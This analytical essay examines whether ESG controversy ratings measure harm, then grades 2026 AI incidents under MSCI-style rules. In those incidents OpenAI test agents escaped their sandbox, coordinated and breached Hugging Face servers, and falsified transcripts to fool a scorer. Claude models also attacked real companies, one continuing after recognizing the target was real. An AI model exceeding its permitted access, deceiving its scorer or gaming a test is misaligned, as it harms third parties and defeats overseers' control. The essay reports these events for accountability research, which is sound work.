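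The same study is one of the few to test RepRisk's grades. Incidents with high severity or high reach led to larger forecast cuts, but novel incidents had about the same effect as others. The severity and reach grades therefore give some information about financial consequences, but there is less support for the extra weight RepRisk gives to novelty, at least as a guide to profits.

MSCI's *When Scandals Are Market Signals* (2025), a podcast about the firm's own research, reports the effect of excluding companies with bad flags from an index of just over 8,000 companies. Removing companies with red and orange flags left returns slightly higher than the index's. Removing those with yellow flags as well lowered returns relative to risk, mainly because large companies have more controversies and their shares did better in this period. Companies that lost a green flag had slower earnings growth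 over the next three years, but with very wide variation. MSCI sells these flags, so it has an interest in showing they are useful.

None of these studies shows that a score measures harm well. A share price reflects what investors expect an event to cost the company, and the people harmed may bear most of the losses themselves. In Krüger's data, share prices didn't react significantly to human rights events, but those events may still have done substantial harm. Prices may not have reacted because the victims had little power to sue or to stop buying the company's products.

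Company size also distorts the comparison. A $100 million loss is 1% of a $10 billion company's value and 0.01% of a $1 trillion company's. If two AI developers of those sizes injured the same number of people and paid the same compensation, the larger one's share price might not visibly move. In MSCI's study, the strict screen for social controversies removed Apple, Amazon and Meta, whose shares had performed strongly. We can't judge from their returns whether MSCI was right to flag them.

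### Volkswagen and Boohoo

Individual scandals can show whether raters noticed a problem before the public did. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. In September 2015, the managers of the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the leader of its industry group, relying heavily on the company questionnaire that S&P Global now runs. About a week later, on September 18, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law. The index managers announced Volkswagen's removal on September 29, effective October 6.

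The index managers acted within two weeks of the accusation, but investors had already read about it in the newspapers. Evidence of the problem had been public for 16 months. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of diesel cars, one of which emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The report didn't name the manufacturers, so software that matches news stories to company names would have missed it, but an engineer who read it might have asked which cars the researchers had tested.

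Boohoo, a British online fashion retailer, had more obvious warning signs. In July 2020 *The Sunday Times* reported that workers at a Leicester factory making clothes for the company could expect to be paid as little as £3.50 an hour, well under half the legal minimum for most adults. MSCI rated Boohoo AA at the time, its second-highest of seven grades. But a Channel 4 documentary had reported similar pay at Leicester factories supplying Boohoo and other retailers in January 2017, and a parliamentary committee had questioned the company about its suppliers in 2018. In September 2020 a review that Boohoo commissioned from the lawyer Alison Levitt found that the allegations were substantially true and that senior directors had known of serious problems by December 2019 at the latest.

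Better detection might have helped with Volkswagen, but press reports had already named Boohoo. Even if an incident record had included those reports, it could have had little effect on a letter grade that averages many topics. A separate controversy flag would have been more useful if the analysts had graded the earlier reports as serious and kept them on file.

Both cases are famous because the ratings failed, so they can't show how often ratings fail. A fair test would take all the companies with high or low ratings in a given year and count how many in each group later had a scandal. It would also count the companies that raters flagged but that had done nothing wrong.

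In Krüger's data, KLD's scores were more strongly related to events from the previous two years than to events in the same year, which fits KLD's practice of updating the scores annually. A score that lags events by a year is a poor warning, but it can still be a fair summary of the past.

### Scores that change after the fact

Researchers who test old scores also need to know what the scores were at the time. In April 2020, Refinitiv changed its method for ESG scores and applied the new method to past years. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared the 2011 to 2017 scores they downloaded in September 2018 with those they downloaded in September 2020. For the same companies and years, the median score was 18% lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the companies in the top tenth under the original scores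 were still there under the new ones.

The changes made the scores seem to predict share returns. The researchers tested whether companies with better environmental and social scores later had higher returns. They found no relationship using the original scores, but in the revised data, a typical difference in scores (one standard deviation) was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. An investor who tested a strategy on the revised scores would have found a profit that nobody could have earned, because those scores didn't exist when the shares would have had to be bought.

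Refinitiv kept changing old scores after the new method was in place. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although the underlying data changed for only 6% of companies. The researchers think the firm may have had a commercial incentive, since investors prefer scores that predict returns. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the claim of unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. Part of the gap between the two percentages could also be innocent, because Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks and a correction to one company's data can move its competitors' scores.

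The researchers found little evidence that new information about negative events had caused the revisions. But incident records have a similar problem. Suppose a database records Volkswagen's fraud under the year the company installed the software, although analysts only learned of it in 2015. A researcher who downloads the data later will see a bad score for 2013 and may conclude that the rater gave two years' warning. Lapse rules can cause the opposite error if a rater deletes archived cases from its history, because a company with a long record of controversies will then look as if it had always behaved well.

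A rater can avoid both errors by saving a dated copy of every score and recording when each event happened, when someone first reported it, and when an analyst graded it. In January 2021, Refinitiv began selling historical data as they stood on each date. An archive covering a dozen AI developers would fit in a spreadsheet.

### How companies respond to a bad rating

A rating could also be useful if it led companies to behave better. Krüger cites Kotchen and Moon (2012), who found that companies that do more harm later improve their policies toward the people affected. Derrien and colleagues cite Gantchev and co-authors (2022), who found that companies with more responsible shareholders improved their ESG performance after environmental and social incidents. These findings are encouraging, but if a study measures improvement with ESG scores, a company can appear to improve by publishing a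 better policy.

Physical measurements avoid this problem. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used KLD's expansion of its ratings to more companies. Companies whose first environmental rating was poor later reduced their toxic emissions more than other companies did, especially in highly regulated industries and where improvements were inexpensive. This is the best reason to think that a bad rating can change conduct. However, companies must report these emissions to the US government, and AI developers have no comparable figure to report.

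Changes in rating methods could let researchers separate companies' conduct from their communication. When Refinitiv changed its method in 2020, many companies' scores changed even though the companies had done nothing different. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) uses this as a natural experiment to study companies' reporting and their actions separately. A downgrade after a real incident is harder to interpret, because the company may be responding to the lawsuit, the bad publicity or a manager's departure rather than the rating.

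After the Levitt review, Boohoo promised reforms, published a list of its suppliers and opened its own factory in Leicester. In November 2023 the BBC's *Panorama* reported that Boohoo's staff were pressing suppliers to cut prices, even on orders they had already agreed. The supplier list is a real improvement, since outsiders can use it to investigate. But a rater that restored Boohoo's grade because of the promises would have missed the price pressure that had encouraged suppliers to underpay workers.

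### Tests for AI developers

The small number of frontier AI developers rules out most of these methods. With 12 developers, a correlation between a score and an outcome has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With the 924 companies in *Aggregate Confusion*, about 0.06 is enough. If two raters of 12 AI developers agreed as closely as the average pair of ESG raters, their correlation would fall short of 0.58.

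Agreement is easier to test on individual incidents than on whole companies, because there are more incidents. Several organizations could grade the same 50 AI incidents without seeing each other's answers and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among any number of raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The six ESG raters scored 0.55 on whole companies. A low value for the incidents would mean that the grades depend too much on who assigns them, but a high value wouldn't mean that the grades are right, because all the graders could be wrong in the same way.

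To test whether controversy scores predict conduct, a rater could study individual model releases instead of companies. It would need an outcome that two people can check independently and that the press doesn't influence. One candidate is whether the developer published the safety information due on the day of the release. The rater should use a duty that applies to all the developers it compares, such as the transparency reports that California requires from large developers, because a developer that made no voluntary promises could never fail a test based on them.

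Suppose the rater follows 40 releases, 10 of them by developers with bad incident records:

| | Releases | Missing or late reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with bad records | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Other developers | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the seven failures had been distributed randomly across releases, four or more would have been in the first group about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still if all four came from one developer, because four failures by the same company are closer to one observation than to four. The rater would need several years of releases to reach a firm conclusion, and the developers would change in the meantime.

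Late paperwork is also very different from the harms that concern people most. For a measure closer to those harms, an independent evaluator could give every developer's newest agent the same staged tasks and count how often it exceeds its permitted access. Because these tests stay out of the incident record, they can serve as a separate check on it. If developers with worse records also release agents that break the rules more often, the record probably reflects something real about how they work. But a staged test measures the model, so it can't show whether managers ignored a warning or hid a failure. An agent may also behave differently if it detects the test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

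The rater could make these tests stricter by publishing forecasts in advance. Before each release, it would state the probability of a specific failure, such as a late report. Afterward, it would calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

> Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. In the example, someone who ignored the incident records and gave every release the average probability of 17.5% would score 0.144. Someone who used the records and forecast 40% for the first group and 10% for the second would score 0.128, an improvement of about 12%. Those are the best forecasts for each group, chosen with hindsight, so a real forecaster would probably gain less. The rater could make a second set of forecasts from policy scores alone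 and see which set scored better.

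## Grading the AI incidents of 2026 under ESG rules

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. Both companies published enough detail for an outsider to try grading the incidents under ESG rules. The illustrative grades below apply MSCI's and Sustainalytics' published methods, but neither firm issued them.

### The Hugging Face breach

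Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way online on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

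About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thinks the agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test, while OpenAI puts more weight on their attempts to look up solutions. The grade should depend on what the developer knew and did, so a rater doesn't have to settle this disagreement.

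In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems. The agents also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. On July 16, when it published the disclosure, the company was still checking whether the breach had affected customer or partner data.

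The agents also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud provider, and stored material in a user's account at another company. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. ESG raters would probably leave this event out because OpenAI was the only company harmed, but it is strong evidence of how much control OpenAI had over its agents.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

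OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the same test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

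### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each case, a Claude model was looking for a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using.

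In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs where this happened, the model recognized that the company was real and continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter more of the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

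Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which also reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

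| Event | Harm | Known extent | Who disclosed it and when | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, exposed internal data | 41 servers; 14 user credentials | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI named itself on July 21 | OpenAI stopped the test and locked away the main model; Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers |
| Anthropic, database | Stolen credentials, access to production data | One company; several hundred rows | Anthropic on July 30 | Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on July 23 and began notifying victims on July 27 |
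| Anthropic, software package | Malicious code, stolen credentials | 15 systems | Anthropic on July 30 | As above; the package registry removed the package |
| Anthropic, web application | Unauthorized access | One company | Anthropic on July 30 | As for the database case |
| Anthropic, January case | Unauthorized access | One third party | Anthropic on September 9 | Anthropic searched more transcripts |

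### Grades under the published rules

The table gives each case's MSCI score under both Ongoing and Partially Concluded status. Partially Concluded arguably fitted both developers by September, since each had started repairs. Where two severity grades are defensible, the table shows both.

| Event | Role | MSCI severity | MSCI score, Ongoing | MSCI score, Partially Concluded | Sustainalytics category |
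|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Direct | Minor or Moderate | 6 or 4 | 7 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Anthropic, database | Direct | Minor or Moderate | 6 or 4 | 7 or 5 | 2, as one event with the other three |
| Anthropic, software package | Direct | Minor | 6 | 7 | Same event |
| Anthropic, web application | Direct | Minor | 6 | 7 | Same event |
| Anthropic, January case | Direct | Minor | 6 | 7 | Same event |

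Scores of 4 in the table get a yellow flag, and all the others get a green one. The severity grades are low because little harm actually occurred. Nobody was injured, and Hugging Face could repair the damage by rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. Under MSCI's criteria, that makes the harm Medium at most, or Minimal if the analyst sees only a data breach without misuse. If the 14 credentials belonged to 14 people, the scale is Limited and the case is Minor at either level of harm.

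An analyst could give OpenAI a Moderate score by opening a separate governance case about the warning signs in May and June, if two influential outside groups or a government agency had criticized the company's oversight. The score would then depend on who had criticized OpenAI as well as on what its staff did.

The agents' attempts at concealment are weaker grounds for the same grade. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. Treating software agents as OpenAI's representatives would stretch MSCI's rule on cover-ups, especially since the company published an account of what the agents did.

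The grade for Anthropic's database case depends on what the rows contained. If each row described a different person, several hundred people were affected, which makes the scale Extensive and the case Moderate. If the rows held stock lists or server settings, the case is Minor. Anthropic could therefore get a worse score than OpenAI, whose agents reached far more systems, simply because Anthropic published a number that an analyst can look up in MSCI's table.

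The table leaves out a much harsher grade that OpenAI could get if the analyst counted everyone at risk. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If all of them counted as affected by Medium harm, the scale would be Extremely Widespread and the case Severe, with a score of 1 and an orange flag. But a precaution is poor evidence that those users were harmed.

Sustainalytics' category descriptions do not settle whether OpenAI belongs in Category 2 or 3. Category 3 seems reasonable because OpenAI's agents entered many systems and exposed private data, but Category 2 is also reasonable because the damage fell mainly on one company, which repaired it quickly. Even a Category 3 impact might not affect the main ESG Risk Rating, which measures only financial risk.

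Sustainalytics' rules on sources would not prevent a higher grade. An analyst grading Anthropic could cite the company's own post and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), which together would meet the formal requirements even for Category 4. However, the PBS story relies on Anthropic's post, so both sources rest on the company's account of its own conduct.

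### Whose case it is

An analyst opening a case on the Hugging Face break-in between July 16 and July 21 could have named only Hugging Face. MSCI's and Sustainalytics' privacy categories also fit the victim better than the attacker. A rater could have recorded the break-in against Hugging Face and then failed to open a second case for OpenAI.

The rater must also assign the developer's case to a theme, and that choice can change the score more than the facts do. Suppose an AI agent opens 1,500 patients' files on a government health portal, and nobody misuses them. MSCI treats unauthorized access to medical data as Medium harm. The patients aren't the developer's customers, so the case would probably go under effects on communities. There, 1,000 affected people are enough for an Extremely Widespread scale, so the case would be Severe and score 1. Under the privacy thresholds, 1,500 people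 is a Low scale, so the same case would be Minor and score 6.

A rater could avoid this by creating a theme for AI agents that exceed their permitted access, with one set of thresholds. Those thresholds would have to count systems as well as people. The 41 servers at Hugging Face and the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package are the best available measures of how far the agents got, but MSCI's criteria have no obvious place for them. The criteria do count "properties", with 10 to 99 classed as a Limited scale, but the examples suggest that the word refers to homes and land.

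### The contractor's error

An analyst could call Anthropic's role in its cases Indirect for two reasons. Irregular was also involved, and METR was still investigating the incidents in September, according to SecurityWeek. MSCI usually chooses Indirect while a company's role is unclear. An Indirect role would add a point to each of Anthropic's scores, which would change the database case's flag from yellow to green if that case is Moderate and Ongoing.

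Direct is a better grade than Indirect because Anthropic's own models broke into the companies. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could have checked the connections before testing or reviewed the records more thoroughly, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. An Indirect grade would give developers a reason to move their riskiest tests to contractors.

The contractor's error doesn't explain how the models behaved once they were online. Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but reasoned that it was not, and the research model stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. A rater could record the open connection and the models' persistence as separate causes, because sealing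 the test environment would fix only the connection.

Suppose models from two other developers had also reached the internet through the same contractor's faulty environment. A rater that counted only break-ins would judge all three developers careless, while one that blamed only the contractor would fault none of them. A rater would be more accurate if it held the contractor responsible for the faulty setup and each developer responsible for failing to check it. It could then look at what each model did with the access.

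### Late disclosure

OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, but five days after the victim went public. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, and the earliest dated from April. More than seven months passed between the January break-in and its disclosure.

These delays would barely affect MSCI's scores, because neither severity nor role depends on when a company discloses an incident, unless someone alleges a cover-up. Under MSCI's one-year rule for Minor cases, the January case could drop off the record in September 2027. The delay wouldn't shorten the case's time on the record, but readers would have seen no sign of it until the company disclosed it.

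Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which used evidence up to June 3. The January break-in and the earliest of the other three had already happened, but the experts could not have known about them. Anthropic didn't know either, so this isn't evidence of bad faith, but it shows that a developer can have a clean record because it hasn't read its own logs.

Databases can also keep incomplete accounts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, dates the break-ins from April to July. It appeared on September 1, eight days before Anthropic disclosed the January case. A rater that imported the entry and never checked it again would have the wrong incident count and starting date.

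### When several developers have similar incidents

If the break-ins were read as Minor, MSCI's fixed scale would give the same score to OpenAI, Anthropic and any other developer with a comparable break-in. An investor could not tell from the scores which developer had ignored warnings or which had searched its own records.

A percentile ranking would separate the developers, but it would ignore how many more controversies one had than another. Suppose LSEG's older model counted each break-in as one controversy and compared only AI developers of the same size class. If no other developer had any controversies, OpenAI would score 75 with one and Anthropic would score 25 with four. Anthropic would also have scored 25 with three, so the January case would not lower its score.

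If two more developers then disclosed one break-in each, OpenAI's score would fall to 62.5 and Anthropic's to 12.5, although neither company had done anything new. The order would stay the same, with Anthropic last. The ranking is based on the number of cases and ignores their size. Anthropic has four cases partly because it went looking for them.

### A modified set of rules

The earlier proposals for grading near misses, rewarding disclosure and checking repairs can be combined into four rules:

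1. The rater grades actual and potential harm separately on MSCI's four levels. The penalty follows the higher grade: 5 points for Minor, 10 for Moderate, 20 for Severe and 40 for Very Severe.
2. Incidents with the same cause count once, at the grade of the worst.
3. A developer gets 85% off if it discloses an incident that no outsider knew about within 15 days of finding it. It gets 25% off if outsiders know about the event but not who was responsible.
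4. The penalty stays in force until an independent evaluator has verified the repair, and then declines gradually.

The point values are illustrative. The 15-day limit matches California's usual deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The discounts depend on how likely others were to discover the incident. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion, so Anthropic needed a large discount to make disclosure worthwhile. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already found an OpenAI hostname in its investigation and would probably have identified the company soon.

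The potential harm at Hugging Face seems Severe. By July 12 the agents could change parts of the company's infrastructure, and the next day they altered a private code repository, though the change never reached a released product. Many people download models and software from the platform, so a change that reached a release could have spread widely. It is also unclear what stopped the agents, because METR doesn't know why many of their runs ended early on July 12, and OpenAI's own alert came a week later. OpenAI's penalty is therefore 20 points, or 15 after the discount.

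Anthropic's database and software package cases each seem Moderate. In the first, Opus 4.7 had one company's credentials and kept attacking. In the second, the package registry's security systems cut short Mythos 5's attack. The web application case is Minor because the model stopped on its own. All three began with the same open internet connection, so the combined deduction is 10 points, or 1.5 after the discount.

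The January case is harder to classify. Anthropic loses another 10 points if the rater treats it as a separate Moderate case that Anthropic disclosed late, but loses no more points if the rater gives it the same cause as the others. Anthropic found the case in August and disclosed it on September 9, so it met the 15-day limit only if it found the case on or after August 25.

| Question | MSCI's rules | Modified rules |
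|---|---|---|
| How does OpenAI do? | 7 out of 10, or 5 if Moderate | Loses 15 points |
| How does Anthropic do? | 7 out of 10, or 5 if Moderate | Loses 1.5 points, or 11.5 with a late January case |
| Which developer has the worse record? | Could be either, or a tie | OpenAI |
| Does the contractor's part matter? | It can raise Anthropic's scores by a point | No |
| When can the record clear? | From July 2027, if all the cases are Minor | Only after an evaluator verifies the repairs |

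*MSCI scores assume a Direct role and Partially Concluded status.*

The biggest change is in the order of the two developers. If the January case adds nothing, most of the gap comes from the potential-harm grade, because without discounts OpenAI would lose 20 points and Anthropic 10. If the January case counts separately, both would lose 20 without discounts, so OpenAI ranks behind Anthropic only because of the discounts.

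### What would count as a repair

Since July, OpenAI has shut down the models in the family responsible, stopped training the main one, and removed the service that the agents had used to reach the internet. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, and METR also investigated. Neither review would satisfy the fourth rule, because OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

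According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation should include looking for the root cause of the misbehavior, such as a training run that rewarded it, and checking whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address that cause. This would make a good standard for a verified repair, although METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

An evaluator of OpenAI could start with a pattern in the company's data. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The evaluator could give OpenAI's newest agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and see whether they give up or look for a way out. It could also stage an alert like the one on June 27, without warning the staff, and see whether anyone stops the test.

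For Anthropic, the evaluator would check that test environments are sealed at every contractor and that staff monitor them during tests. A separate test would show whether new models stop when they find that a target is real. If the models pass but the environments still leak, Anthropic has fixed only one of the two causes.

The rule is much stricter than MSCI's. Suppose an evaluator verifies OpenAI's repairs on January 1, 2027, and the rater classes the breach as a management failure with a three-year half-life. OpenAI would still lose 7.5 points in January 2030, and the case would close in January 2033.

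### Where the modified rules could go wrong

The rater has a lot of discretion in grading potential harm. If it judged that the agents at Hugging Face had come close to causing a catastrophe, the grade would be Very Severe and OpenAI would lose 30 points instead of 15. If it gave more weight to the fact that no altered software reached the public, the grade might be Moderate and the loss 7.5 points. Reasonable people could defend any of these grades, and a developer could fairly object that the rater was punishing it for something that didn't happen.

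The discount could be too generous. Anthropic's models broke into three companies and ran malicious code on 15 systems. The July cases lowered its score by 1.5 points, less than a third of the penalty for one undiscounted Minor case, which the affected companies might find hard to accept. A smaller discount would look fairer, but by the earlier calculation it would give the next developer a reason not to disclose a break-in that the victims had not noticed.

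The deadline is hard to check because it runs from the date the developer discovers the incident, which usually only the developer knows. It also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, since one that has never searched its test records has nothing to disclose and loses no points. That developer would rank above both OpenAI and Anthropic. The cap on scores for developers whose conduct outsiders can't see would reduce this advantage. The rater could also give credit for a documented search, whatever the result.

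Grouping incidents by cause relies on the developer's explanation of the cause. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models act as their developer intends. A rater that disagreed could treat the July cases as two failures, an open connection and a model that kept attacking real targets, and lower the score for each. Because this choice changes the score, the rater would need access to the transcripts rather than a summary.

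Verification also depends on a few evaluators who need developers' cooperation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR also says it was aware while drafting and editing that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. If an evaluator's finding also decided when a penalty ended, the developer would have a stronger reason to choose a lenient evaluator, so the rater should choose instead.
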